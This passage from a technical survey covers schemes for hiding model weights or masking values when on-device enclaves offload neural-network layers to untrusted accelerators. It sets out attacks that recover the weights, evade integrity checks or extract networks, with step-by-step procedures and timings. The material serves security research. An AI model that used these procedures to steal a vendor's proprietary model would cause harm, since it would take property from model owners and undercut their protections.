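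$$W_{\text{pre}} = \widetilde W H^{-1} + (W_{\text{pre}} - W).$$

This looks like the learning with errors (LWE) problem, with the weights of the public pre-trained model as $b$, the disguised weights as $A$, the secret transformation as $s$, and the changes from fine-tuning as the errors.

Liu and colleagues found three faults in this argument. The most basic is that the argument runs in the wrong direction. Proving that ArrowCloak is at least as hard to break as LWE is to solve requires showing that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. Writing ArrowCloak in the form of an LWE problem does not show this, since easy problems can have that form too.

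The conversion to whole numbers also makes the equation false, because it multiplies each matrix by the same large factor before rounding. With a factor of 1,000, the true statement $0.25\times2=0.5$ becomes $250\times2{,}000=500$, where the left side is 1,000 times the right. In addition, LWE needs a uniformly random matrix and independent errors, but the disguised weights and the supposed errors both depend on the vendor's weights.

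Wang and colleagues had checked that the errors followed a bell curve and were large enough. Liu and colleagues repeated the bell-curve check on six models. All 73 layers of a BERT model passed, but only one of 48 layers in a ViT model did, and none of the 128 layers in either of two image generators. Liu and colleagues also built a model whose errors followed a bell curve by design, and their attack still recovered 99.9 percent of its column order.

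### Removing the shared mask

Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak with an attack called ArrowRevelio, published in August 2026. The attack exploits the fact that ArrowCloak adds multiples of the same vector $v$ to every column.

If each column in the earlier example had a third weight, and $v$ pointed along that third coordinate, the disguised columns might be $(2.05, -1.4, 30)$ and $(6.2, 7.8, 50)$. These point in nearly the same direction, and neither resembles any column in the ancestor. But an attacker who knows the direction of $v$ can delete the third number from every column in both the disguised matrix and the ancestor, then match what remains as before.

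In a real matrix $v$ does not line up with a coordinate, and the attacker has to find it. ArrowRevelio does this in four steps:

1. Subtract the average column from all the disguised columns and apply singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the directions along which a matrix varies most. The strongest direction, $\hat u$, is an estimate of the direction of $v$.
2. Remove the component along $\hat u$ from every column of the disguised matrix and of the public ancestor, using the projection $I-\hat u\hat u^\top$.
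3. Compare the remaining directions and find the best one-to-one matching for the whole matrix.
4. For each matched pair, find the scale $p$ and mask amount $b$ for which $p\,w_{\text{pre}} + b\,\hat u$ is closest to the disguised column. Then subtract $b\,\hat u$ from the disguised column and divide by $p$.

The first step works because $v$ is a sum of many columns, which makes it long, and because some multiple of it appears in nearly every column. In the layers that Liu and colleagues measured, the estimated direction of $v$ was never more than 0.032 degrees off. ArrowCloak's efficiency depends on reusing $v$ this way, since the enclave then needs only one product $Xv$ per layer.

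ArrowRevelio needs no queries and no training. On BERT it took 11.5 seconds. Across six models, it matched between 99.92 and 100 percent of the columns correctly. The recovered classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39 percent of test inputs for ViT, 97.94 percent for GPT-2 and 99.54 percent for BERT. The recovered ViT's accuracy was 90.78 percent, compared with 92.37 percent for the original. The two recovered image generators were less exact. In six sample pictures, the recovered emoji generator reproduced the main subject but differed from the original in details such as accessories and backgrounds.

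A natural fix is to use more mask vectors. Liu and colleagues tested masks of rank 64 to 512 on BERT, whose weight columns have 768 dimensions, using the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They compared how much arithmetic the enclave did with how much it would do if it ran the same layers entirely by itself.

| Mask rank | Columns matched | Agreement with the original | Enclave arithmetic, relative to full shielding |
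|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The attack found the rank automatically each time and could still match nearly every column. The copies got worse because the attacker can't separate the vendor's weights from the mask within the masked directions, so the fit fills those directions with the ancestor's weights. At rank 512, the masked directions make up two thirds of the space, and the copy agrees with the original about half the time. But at that rank the enclave does as much arithmetic as it would without offloading. An attacker might also do better than the table shows, since ArrowRevelio does not train its copies on answers from the protected model.

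### Stacking disguises and comparing several views

Another possible repair is to combine several cheap disguises. Zhou and colleagues showed in September 2026 that any combination of the four types, in any order, reduces to one formula:

$$\widetilde W = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi.$$

Here $S$ is a sparse mask, $L$ is a low-rank mask, $D$ is a diagonal matrix that rescales the columns, and $\Pi$ is a permutation matrix that reorders them. The proof is mostly routine algebra. Two rescalings in a row make one rescaling, two reorderings make one reordering, and a rescaled low-rank mask still has low rank, so applying more disguises changes the secret values but not the form of the problem. SOTER and TSQP use only $D$, LoRO uses only $L$, and ArrowCloak uses $L$, $D$ and $\Pi$.

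Many designs also change their secrets regularly so that an attacker cannot study one disguise for long. But the weights stay the same, so each change gives the attacker another disguised copy of them. Collapse, the attack by Zhou and colleagues, compares these copies. In the main version, $L$, $D$ and $\Pi$ change each time while $S$ stays fixed.

The attacker first works out how the column order differs between views by counting independent directions, a count that rescaling does not change. Suppose each low-rank mask has rank 2 and the attacker takes 32 columns from each of two views. If both sets come from the same 32 original columns, the 64 disguised columns span only 36 independent directions, 32 from the weights and two from each mask. If one column in the second set comes from a different original column, the count is 37. The attacker starts with random sets and swaps in columns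 that lower the count until it reaches 36. The attacker then finds which columns correspond by removing one column from each set at a time, and can add the remaining columns one by one.

The second stage removes the low-rank masks. The attacker takes two separate blocks of columns from the same pair of views. The blocks contain different original columns, so the only directions they share are those of the two masks. Repeating this with another pair of views gives a second set of mask directions. Let $B_{01}$ and $B_{23}$ hold the mask directions from the two pairs, and let $y_0$ and $y_2$ be the same column as it appears in one view from each pair. The two versions differ only in scale and masking, so

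$$y_0 = \gamma y_2 + B_{01}\alpha - B_{23}\beta,$$

where $\gamma$ is the ratio of the scales and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ give the amounts of masking. With rank-2 masks, BERT provides 768 equations for only nine unknowns. Solving them lets the attacker subtract the mask, $B_{01}\alpha$, from $y_0$.

This leaves the original columns rescaled, in an unknown order, and with the sparse mask still on them. In the third stage, the attacker matches them to the public ancestor's columns by direction, as in ArrowMatch. Entries that still differ unusually from the ancestor's probably belong to the sparse mask, so the attacker replaces them with the ancestor's values. A short round of training on at most 1 percent of the task data corrects most of the remaining errors.

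Collapse's surrogates were almost as accurate as the unprotected models. These are some of the results from Zhou and colleagues, with the average over all ten combinations of model and task, each run once:

| Model and task | LoRO | ArrowCloak | All four disguises | Unprotected | Black-box baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 90.36% | 89.82% | 90.62% | 90.44% | 68.44% |
| BERT-Base, MNLI | 84.86% | 83.59% | 83.69% | 84.67% | 45.80% |
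| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SST-2 | 93.75% | 94.14% | 92.38% | 94.14% | 51.17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MNLI | 89.26% | 88.48% | 89.28% | 91.41% | 72.36% |
| Average of all ten | 90.63% | 90.33% | 89.97% | 91.11% | 62.51% |

Under these disguises, changing the secrets more often can make the weights easier to recover. Keeping the secrets fixed does not protect ArrowCloak, since ArrowRevelio needs only one view. Also changing the sparse mask each time would complicate Collapse. Zhou and colleagues outline how they would adapt it but give no measurements for that version.

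### Disguises that mix columns

All these attacks rely on each disguised column coming from one original column. Zhou and colleagues therefore propose an extended disguise, $O_{\text{ext}}$, which also mixes columns and rows. It uses two secret matrices, $M_X$ and $M_W$, and sends the accelerator

$$XM_X \quad\text{and}\quad M_X^{-1}(W+S+L)M_W.$$

When the accelerator multiplies these, $M_X$ cancels out. The enclave then removes $M_W$ and the masks. In the tested version, each mixing matrix secretly pairs the columns and replaces each column with a combination of the two in its pair. The inverse also works on pairs, so applying it takes little computation. One block of BERT took 903 milliseconds with $O_{\text{ext}}$ and 923 with ArrowCloak.

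Against $O_{\text{ext}}$, Collapse's surrogates averaged 62.23 percent, about the same as the black-box baseline, but individual results varied widely. The ViT surrogate scored 53.40 percent, compared with a baseline of 68.44 percent, while the smaller Qwen model reached 66.94 percent on SST-2, compared with a baseline of 51.17 percent. An attacker can always ignore the disguised weights and start from the public ancestor, so a score below the baseline shows only that this particular attack used those weights poorly, not that the disguise is safer than full shielding.

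Zhou and colleagues ran Collapse without adapting it to the new disguise, and they say they claim no general security for $O_{\text{ext}}$. ArrowCloak also held up well against the attack it was designed to stop. Pairing columns alone would probably not be enough, since 768 columns form only 294,528 pairs and an attacker could compare each disguised column with all of them. Also mixing the rows makes such a search harder, but nobody has published an attempt at one.

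GroupCover mixes larger groups, which hides the columns better but adds more overhead. Its weakness may be how it chooses the groups. Zhou and colleagues note that it groups similar columns instead of choosing at random, and that fine-tuned columns stay close to the pretrained columns they came from. An attacker could therefore use the public model to guess which columns belong together, though Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

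ConvShatter, a disguise for image models, claims better protection than GroupCover and higher speed. Zheng, Li and Ding (2026), in *MirageNet*, split each filter $W_i$ of a convolution into a part of its own, $B_i$, and a secret combination of shared filters $P_k$:

$$W_i = B_i + \sum_k \alpha_kP_k.$$

The accelerator holds the $B_i$ and the $P_k$, shuffled and mixed with decoy filters, while the enclave keeps the coefficients $\alpha_k$. In the ConvShatter paper's tests, surrogate models were 0.56 times as accurate as the black-box baseline against ConvShatter and 1.14 times as accurate against GroupCover. For the image classifier AlexNet on CIFAR-10, ConvShatter processed 5,860 images per second and GroupCover 4,560.

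These results need caution. The paper is an unfinished draft whose abstract still contains a note to replace the headline speed figure with the real one. A ratio of 0.56 again suggests an attack that started from misleading weights. There is also a visible weakness in the formula. The efficient version uses the same coefficients for every filter in a layer, so the secret combination cancels out when an attacker subtracts one filter's own part from another's:

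$$B_i - B_j = W_i - W_j.$$

The attacker would still have to identify the decoys and undo the channel shuffling, but the mask would no longer hide the differences between filters. Zheng and colleagues do not report such an attack.

### Models without a public ancestor

ArrowMatch depends on the public ancestor from its first step. ArrowRevelio and Collapse can remove low-rank masks without the ancestor, but they need it to restore the column order and estimate the scales. A similar public model cannot replace it. When Liu and colleagues gave ArrowRevelio an independently trained GPT-2 model with the same architecture, it matched 0.09 percent of the columns, and the copy's accuracy was 51.83 percent on a two-way choice. With the right ancestor, it matched all the columns, and the copy's accuracy was 91.06 percent.

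An attacker who doesn't know the ancestor can test several candidates. For each disguised column, Liu and colleagues measured the gap between the best and second-best matches. The gap averaged 0.805 for the true ancestor and 0.009 for the unrelated model, so the true ancestor is easy to recognise if it is among the attacker's candidates.

Wang and colleagues suggest that if the vendor trained a model from scratch and never released it, ArrowCloak still works and the simpler disguises may also be adequate. None of the three attacks was tested on such a model, so the suggestion rests on a lack of known attacks. It is most plausible for disguises that reorder columns, because the attacker has nothing to compare the order with. Even then, Collapse's first two stages could remove the low-rank masks and leave the attacker with the true columns, shuffled and rescaled.

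The other disguises that need little computation protect less. A sparse mask leaves most of the weights exposed, and Zheng and colleagues cite a finding from the GroupCover paper that altered weights can stand out when an attacker sorts the values by size. SOTER's scaling leaves only one unknown number per offloaded layer. In a ReLU network without biases, a positive factor does not change the predicted label, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu h)=\mu\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and every score grows or shrinks by the same proportion. An attacker could use such a layer as it is, so whatever protection SOTER gives that network comes from the one-fifth of layers it keeps inside the enclave.

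## Masks on the values sent out, and what happens when they are reused

To solve for a layer, an attacker needs its true inputs and outputs. An enclave can therefore block the attack by masking the values it sends out, even if it doesn't disguise the weights. But computing the correction term for each new mask takes as much work as computing the offloaded layer itself. Storing a few masks and recombining them reduces this work, but in February 2026, Saini and colleagues showed how an attacker can remove such masks.

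### Mask, offload, restore

As in Slalom, the enclave sends out $x+r$ instead of $x$ and subtracts the correction term $Wr$ from the accelerator's result. If the vendor has disguised the weights, the enclave also undoes the disguise.

Masking needs whole-number arithmetic, so Tramèr and Boneh multiply every input and weight in the network by 256 and round. The layer's output is then scaled by 256², so the enclave divides it by 256 and rounds again before the next layer. All sums wrap around at a prime $p$, and the top of the range represents negative numbers. The prime has to be large enough that no true value wraps around by accident.

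With $p = 101$, an input of −3 becomes 98. The enclave adds a mask of 40 to get $98 + 40 = 138$, which wraps around to 37, and sends that out. The accelerator multiplies 37 by a single weight of 2 and returns 74. Subtracting the correction term, $2 \times 40 = 80$, gives $74 - 80 = -6$, the right answer. The device's owner has seen 37, but each of the 101 possible inputs has exactly one mask that produces 37, and all masks are equally likely, so the owner learns nothing about the input. Ordinary decimals don't have this property. If the mask is between −50 and 50 and the sum is 52, the input must be at least 2.

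### What a correction term costs

A linear layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16,777,216 weights and needs that many multiplications per token. Computing $Wr$ for a fresh mask takes the same number. The enclave can do this on the spot, do it in advance, download the result from a server, or build it from a stored pool. This table gives the cost for one such layer, with four bytes per number:

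| Source of the correction term | Enclave multiplications per token | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Computed on the spot | 16,777,216 | 64 MB for the weights |
| Computed in advance, used once | 16,777,216, but earlier | 16 KB per token |
| Sent by a server, used once | None | 16 KB per token |
| Pool of 10 masks | 81,920 | 0.3 MB in total |

The 16 KB covers only the correction term, because the enclave can regenerate the mask from a short secret seed. Even so, a model with 200 layers of this size would use about 3 MB of correction terms per token, or 3 GB for a thousand tokens.

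Tramèr and Boneh encrypt the correction terms and keep them in ordinary memory or on disk, which requires a lot of memory or a fast drive. *DarKnight* (2020) objects that the enclave then has to decrypt some of them after every linear layer, and that keeping them inside the enclave would fill its memory. Zheng and colleagues propose fetching the terms while the GPU is busy. Using prepared terms is fairly quick. When *SpliTEE* (2026) adapted Slalom's masks to a language model, generating 400 tokens took 2 seconds longer than with its own method, which adds statistical noise instead.

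Preparing the terms takes the most computation. Computing them in advance suits a device that is often idle, but it doesn't reduce the enclave's total work. A server could compute them instead, as Saini and colleagues suggest, but the device would then depend on a network connection, which on-device models are often meant to avoid.

A pool avoids both problems. At startup, the enclave stores $K$ random masks $n_1,\dots,n_K$ and their correction terms $Wn_1,\dots,Wn_K$. For each use it draws random coefficients $\alpha_i$ and computes

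$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i n_i,\qquad Wr = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i\,(Wn_i).$$

With $K = 10$, the layer in the table needs about 205 times fewer multiplications than a fresh correction term would.

Saini and colleagues measured the difference on an Intel SGX server with an A100 GPU, masking one linear layer in each of the 32 blocks of LLaMA-3 8B. The first token of an answer to a 128-token prompt took 187 seconds with fresh masks computed on the spot and 3.61 seconds with a pool of ten.

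### Why a pool leaks

The coefficients change every time, but every mask is a combination of the same $K$ stored vectors. The masks therefore stay within a $K$-dimensional subspace, and an attacker who knows that subspace can discard the components of the masked values that lie in it and read the remaining components unmasked.

Suppose the pool holds the single mask $(1, 2, 3)$ and the enclave must hide the input $(5, 1, 4)$. It draws the coefficient 7 and sends out $(5, 1, 4) + 7 \times (1, 2, 3) = (12, 15, 25)$. In any multiple of the mask, the second entry is twice the first and the third is three times the first, so the mask cancels when the attacker computes $2\times12 - 15 = 9$ and $3\times12 - 25 = 11$. These equal $2x_1 - x_2$ and $3x_1 - x_3$ for the true input. The attacker therefore has two equations for three unknowns, whatever the coefficient was. For a layer with 4,096 inputs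 and a pool of ten masks, the attacker gets 4,086 equations for 4,096 unknowns.

The attacker first has to find the subspace. If the enclave masks the same input repeatedly, subtracting one output from another leaves only the difference between their masks. Slightly more than $K$ repetitions reveal the whole subspace. The attacker doesn't need to know $K$, because the number of independent directions stops growing when it reaches $K$.

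*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, September 2026) reports the same flaw in *Slalom at the Carnival*, a 2024 extension of Slalom that builds its masks by summing randomly chosen vectors from a public list. The server can cancel every vector on the list and learn part of the client's private input.

### The attack on TransLinkGuard

*TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) locks a language model by reordering the weights in each layer, so that the layer works only if its input arrives in a matching secret order. In each block, the accelerator runs attention, the first part of the feed-forward network and the activation function. The enclave then takes the activation's output, adds a mask, rearranges the result and sends it back for the block's last linear layer. Afterwards, the enclave subtracts the correction term and puts the values in the order that the next block expects.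 Without the mask, the device's owner could work out the secret order by comparing the values entering and leaving the enclave.

The TransLinkGuard paper describes a fresh mask for every inference and does not mention a pool. It leaves computing the correction terms to the vendor, or to the enclave "in an offline phase", and its figure of less than 0.1 percent extra computation excludes this work. Li, Xie and colleagues report that the masked layers hold about a third of the network's parameters, so preparing the terms would take roughly a third as much arithmetic as running the network. Saini and colleagues argue that a practical version would need a pool, and they attacked their own simulation of such a version, with $K = 10$. The attack therefore breaks a likely implementation of TransLinkGuard but not the published protocol.

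The attack recovers one block at a time:

1. The attacker sends the enclave a vector of zeros slightly more than ten times. Each output is a pure mask in the secret order. From these the attacker builds a filter, a matrix that turns every possible mask into zero.
2. The attacker sends a vector with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, then applies the filter to the output. The result matches one column of the filter, and the number of that column is the position to which the enclave moved the 1.
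3. The attacker repeats this for every other position, which gives the complete order and unlocks the weights of the block's last linear layer. The same procedure on the enclave's final output gives the order for the next block.

Recovering one block's secret order took this long on a single processor thread:

| Model | Length of the masked vector | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
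| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,672 | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,248 | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

At that rate, all 32 blocks of the 8B model would take a little over three hours. The reconstructed model matched the original's accuracy of 82.34 percent on a set of school mathematics problems. It ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the enclave. Unlike the attacks on disguised weights, this one doesn't need a public ancestor.

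The attack requires tampering, with the attacker replacing the values that enter the enclave with chosen ones. The owner can do this because the activation runs outside the enclave. Saini and colleagues mention, but do not test, that an enclave could check for suspicious inputs such as repeated zeros and limit the number of queries. Blocking zeros would not hide the subspace, because repeating an ordinary prompt also reveals it.

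### The integrity checks of SOTER and TSQP

SOTER and TSQP instead use a similar pool to catch an owner who alters the accelerator's results. According to Saini and colleagues, the enclave stores ten secret inputs and the correct output for each. During inference, it combines the inputs at random into a new test input and sends it to the accelerator hidden among the real inputs. Because the layer is linear, the enclave can work out the correct answer from the ten stored outputs. If the accelerator returns a different answer for the test input, the enclave stops.

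The attacker wants to recognise the test inputs, answer those correctly and alter the rest. All the test inputs lie in one ten-dimensional subspace, but here the attacker sees them mixed with real data. Saini and colleagues therefore collect two separate sets of vectors, each from slightly more than ten inferences, and calculate which directions the two sets share. The real inputs differ between the sets, so the only shared directions are those of the test inputs. Any later vector in this subspace is a test.

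The attacker only needs to observe the traffic before starting to alter results, and the attack identified the tests every time once each set covered at least ten inferences. But Saini and colleagues simulated the real inputs by drawing them from a normal distribution. Activations in a trained network are often correlated, so two sets of activations could share other directions, and the attacker might then mistake some real inputs for tests.

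Getting past the check lets the owner feed chosen values into the enclave unnoticed. This doesn't reveal any weights by itself, but it makes the weights of a shielded linear layer much easier to solve for.

Tramèr and Boneh had already described a safer check, based on Freivalds' test. They draw a secret random vector $s$ and compute $s^\top W$ once, in advance. To check a result $y$ for the input $x$, the enclave compares $s^\top y$ with $(s^\top W)x$, which takes 8,192 multiplications for a 4,096 by 4,096 layer. The vector $s$ never leaves the enclave, so the accelerator's owner has no test inputs to collect. With two such checks per layer, they put the chance of an incorrect result getting through a 50-layer network at less than one in 22 billion.

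### Larger pools and better masks

Saini and colleagues tried two simple fixes to the pool of stored masks. In the first, the enclave combined a random subset of the masks each time. The combined masks still lay in the same subspace, so the attacker only needed more samples. In the second, they enlarged the pool, and the attack time grew in proportion to $K$.

An enclave runs out of memory long before the pool is large enough to be safe. For LLaMA-3 8B, an enclave with 128 MB has room for at most 56 masks per block, even with nothing else stored. In the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, a pool of 2,048 masks would use as much memory as the weights and still leave half of the input's dimensions exposed. A pool of 4,096 independent masks would cover every dimension and give perfect masks, but combining the stored correction terms would take 16,777,216 multiplications, as many as computing a new correction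 term from scratch.

Merbaum and colleagues make fresh masks with less computation. They build each mask from a public matrix $G$ that has more columns than rows, by adding up a few randomly chosen columns multiplied by random factors. Under a standard cryptographic assumption called learning parity with noise, the sum looks uniformly random to anyone who doesn't know which columns went into it. No small subspace contains all the masks, because the columns of $G$ span the whole space. The enclave stores the product $WG$ and gets the correction term by adding up the matching columns, multiplied by the same factors. Under the paper's rule for choosing the number of columns, a 4,096 by 4,096 layer would need about 160 columns per mask at the usual 128-bit security level. Computing the correction term would then take around 650,000 multiplications, about 1/26 as many as for a uniform mask.

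The drawback is that $WG$ takes a lot of storage. If $G$ has three times as many columns as rows, a ratio that the paper's analysis of these matrices supports, $WG$ would take 192 MB for this one layer, three times as much as the weights. It can't simply stay in ordinary memory, because the owner could watch which columns the enclave reads and reconstruct the mask. The need for this much protected memory rules out small enclaves, such as those on most phones.

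Maverick's main version also assumes that the weights are public. An extension hides them by adding a matrix that looks random. The enclave has a secret shortcut for multiplying by this matrix, so it can correct the result with little computation. Merbaum and colleagues prove this version secure under similar assumptions but give no timings for it. They did time MOSAIC, another 2026 system, which hides both the inputs and the weights. With one trusted and three untrusted H200 server GPUs, it ran a 72-billion-parameter model at 1.8 tokens per second.

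### Fewer boundaries need fewer masks

An enclave that prepares its own correction terms could instead run the layer itself with the same total arithmetic. Running the layer would avoid storing the terms and sending values back and forth, but the enclave would need access to the weights. Offloading the layer with fresh masks saves time only if the enclave can prepare the terms while the device is idle, or if a server prepares them.

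Two offloaded linear layers can share one mask if nothing nonlinear lies between them, since together they are equivalent to a single linear layer. Tramèr and Boneh combined integrity checks in a similar way. They removed the activation between the two halves of each MobileNet convolution so that the enclave could check both halves at once. This increased their system's speed from 3.6 to 6.4 times that of running everything in the enclave.

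Most linear layers have an activation function between them, and the enclave cannot remove a mask after the activation has been applied. If the activation runs on the accelerator, the enclave therefore has to remove the mask first, which lets the owner read the activation's true input and output.

TransLinkGuard has this problem even with a fresh mask every time. The owner can read the activation's output as it enters the enclave and the block's final output after the enclave has removed the mask. The only steps between the two are one linear layer, a reordering, and the addition of an earlier value that the owner can also read. In a Llama model, all of these steps are linear. For the 8B model, the owner could record slightly more than 18,432 tokens and, if the values vary enough, solve for the layer with its outputs already in the order that the next block needs. This would give a working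 copy without tampering or finding the secret orders.

Neither paper reports trying this. Li, Xie and colleagues considered an attacker who replaces the layer and the reordering with a single matrix, but their attacker trained that matrix on a small set of labelled examples instead of solving for it. On one language task, the resulting copy scored 45.40 percent, close to the black-box baseline of 41.69 percent. Training from so few examples is much harder than solving linear equations, so the result provides little evidence about an attacker who records the values on both sides of the layer.

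## What changes when a shielded block contains two linear layers

Linear equations are enough to recover a single shielded linear layer, but not a block with a second linear layer and an activation function between the two. Such a block computes

$$y = W_2\,\phi(W_1x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function. The attacker still sees $x$ and $y$, but the hidden activation $\phi(W_1x+b_1)$ never leaves the enclave.

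Each weight in $W_2$ now multiplies a hidden value that the attacker doesn't know. Recording more inputs doesn't help directly, because each one produces new hidden values. The attacker could write those values in terms of $W_1$, but then the equations are no longer linear and the usual way of solving them doesn't work. Any shorter block has either two adjacent linear layers or at most one, so a linear-activation-linear block is the smallest with this property.

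### The activation has to sit between the layers

Without an activation in between, the two layers collapse into one, biases included:

$$W_2(W_1x+b_1)+b_2 = (W_2W_1)x + (W_2b_1+b_2).$$

Suppose the enclave holds

$$W_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{bmatrix},\qquad W_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix},\qquad W_2W_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 2 & 6 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Three input-output pairs are enough to solve for the combined bias and the product of $W_1$ and $W_2$. The attacker can't work out the individual matrices, because infinitely many pairs have the same product. But a copy of the network only needs the product, so shielding the second layer uses enclave time without adding protection.

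Batch normalisation and average pooling are linear after training, so putting them between the two layers doesn't help either. In Tramèr and Boneh's modified MobileNet, for example, an attacker could solve for both halves of a convolution together if an enclave shielded them as one block.

### Different weights, same block

Even with an activation between the two layers, the inputs and outputs don't fully determine the weights. A hidden neuron consists of one row of $W_1$, its bias, and the matching column of $W_2$. Reordering the hidden neurons leaves every output the same. With ReLU, so does doubling a neuron's row and bias and halving its column, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(2z) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. This doesn't work with GELU or SiLU, because doubling their input doesn't double their output.

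These symmetries don't protect the model. An attacker may end up with weights that differ from the vendor's, but every equivalent version works equally well as a copy.

A neuron's sign causes more trouble. ReLU, GELU and SiLU all satisfy

$$\phi(z) - \phi(-z) = z,$$

so reversing the sign of a neuron's row and bias changes the block's output only by a linear term. Many attacks measure how the output bends, and a linear term doesn't bend. They therefore find each neuron's weights without knowing their overall sign, and need another step to settle it.

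### Six groupings compared

| Shielded block | Visible | Unknown | Remaining symmetries | Best known kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, activation | Input and activated output | $W$, $b$ | None | Linear equations from recorded values |
| Activation, linear, activation | Input and activated output | $W$, $b$ | None | Linear equations from recorded values |
| Linear, activation, linear | $x$, $y$ | $W_1$, $b_1$, $W_2$, $b_2$ | Order of hidden neurons; also their scale with ReLU | Switching points (ReLU) or curvature (GELU, SiLU), with chosen inputs |
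| Gated feed-forward | $x$, $y$ | Gate, value and output matrices | Order of hidden neurons; scale between value and output weights | Curvature and paired queries, with chosen inputs |
| Attention | All token vectors going in and out | Query, key, value and output matrices | Order of heads; many changes that leave the matrix products the same | Linear equations for a single head; open for several heads |
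| Residual block with normalisation | $x$, $y$ | The inner block's weights and the normalisation's parameters | Those of the inner block; scale between normalisation and first layer | Subtract $x$, then attack the inner block; untested through the normalisation |

Attention is the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention head compares a query vector $W_qx$ with the key vectors $W_kx$ of the available tokens, and softmax turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1. The head averages the tokens' value vectors $W_vx$ using these weights, then multiplies the average by $W_o$.

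The enclave hides everything between these four matrices, but linear equations would still recover a single head, at least if it has no biases or position information. With one token, the share is always 1 and the output is $Mx$, where $M = W_oW_v$, so the attacker can solve for $M$. With two tokens, the output for the second is

$$y_2 = M\big(p\,x_1 + (1-p)\,x_2\big),$$

where $p$ is the share it gives to the first. The attacker knows everything in this equation except $p$. Having solved for $p$, the attacker can use

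$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = x_2^\top A\,(x_1 - x_2),$$

where $A$ is $W_q^\top W_k$ divided by a known constant. This is linear in the entries of $A$, and $A$ and $M$ together are enough to run the head.

Real models run many attention heads in parallel and sum their outputs, so the attacker can't isolate each head's contribution. The attacker can still use one-token inputs to recover the sum of the heads' $M$ matrices. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu list attention among the parts that an attack on a complete language model would still have to handle.

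A residual block adds its input back to its output, giving $y = x + g(x)$. Hasan and Vassilev (2026) point out in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* that this doesn't hide $g(x)$, because the attacker knows $x$ and can subtract it. Normalisation is more of an obstacle. If the enclave normalises the values just before the first linear layer, the attacker can choose the direction of the vector that enters the layer but can't make it arbitrarily long. Normalisation also adds its own curvature to the output. Hasan and Vassilev avoid both problems by assuming that the attacker can supply values after the normalisation.

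### Finding where a ReLU switches on

A block with a ReLU between its two linear layers is piecewise linear, and its slope changes only where a hidden neuron switches on or off. An attacker who can choose the inputs can find these switching points and use them to separate the neurons.

Take a block with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 + 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 3x_2 - 2).$$

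The attacker holds $x_2$ at 0 and increases $x_1$. The output stays at 0 until $x_1 = -0.5$, then rises by 6 per unit until $x_1 = 2$, and by 4 per unit after that. The attacker locates the two switching points exactly by extending the straight pieces until they meet.

At the switching point $(2,0)$, the attacker takes a small step $\varepsilon$ forwards and backwards in some direction $\Delta$ and computes

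$$f(x+\varepsilon\Delta) + f(x-\varepsilon\Delta) - 2f(x).$$

Everything that is linear near this point cancels, including the other neuron's contribution, leaving $\varepsilon\,a\,|w\cdot\Delta|$, where $w$ holds the switching neuron's weights and $a$ is its weight in the next layer. A step along $x_1$ gives $-2\varepsilon$, a step along $x_2$ gives $-6\varepsilon$, and a step along both gives $-8\varepsilon$. The first two results show that the sizes of the neuron's two weights are in the ratio 1 to 3. The weights have the same sign, since opposite signs would have given $-4\varepsilon$ for the combined step. The neuron's value is zero at $(2,0)$, so if its weights are scaled to 1 and 3, its bias is −2.

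The same three steps at $(-0.5, 0)$ give $6\varepsilon$, $3\varepsilon$ and $3\varepsilon$, which means weights in the ratio 2 to −1 and a bias of 1. The attacker now knows both neurons except for their sign and their overall scale, which doesn't matter. To settle the sign, the attacker takes both versions of each neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$, and solves for the four weights and the bias that reproduce the block's output. This problem is linear, so five suitable input-output pairs are enough. The solution has weights of 3 and −2 for the correct versions and zero for the other two weights and the bias.

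At an enclave boundary, the attacker usually gets more information, because $y$ is a long vector instead of a single number. Each switching point then reveals a multiple of the neuron's whole column of $W_2$. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) is about using vector outputs in this kind of attack.

### From shallow networks to unknown architectures

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended the method to deeper ReLU networks in 2020. After recovering one layer, the attacker can compute its output and treat the next layer as the first. The slow part was searching for the signs, which took exponential time. The researchers also limit their result to small, fully connected networks with a few layers, 64-bit arithmetic, and fully precise inputs and outputs.

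*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) replaced the exponential search with a polynomial-time method. Its largest example has 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights. The method also applies to convolutions and to activation functions with sharp bends, such as leaky ReLU, but not to smooth ones such as sigmoid. It assumes no skip connections, so it does not apply to residual blocks unless the attacker can subtract the input separately.

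Two papers extended cryptanalytic extraction to other activation functions. Qi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions*, covered five more, including leaky ReLU and ELU. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, covered a class that includes GELU and SiLU. They conclude that neither a smooth activation function nor a secret one gives effective protection.

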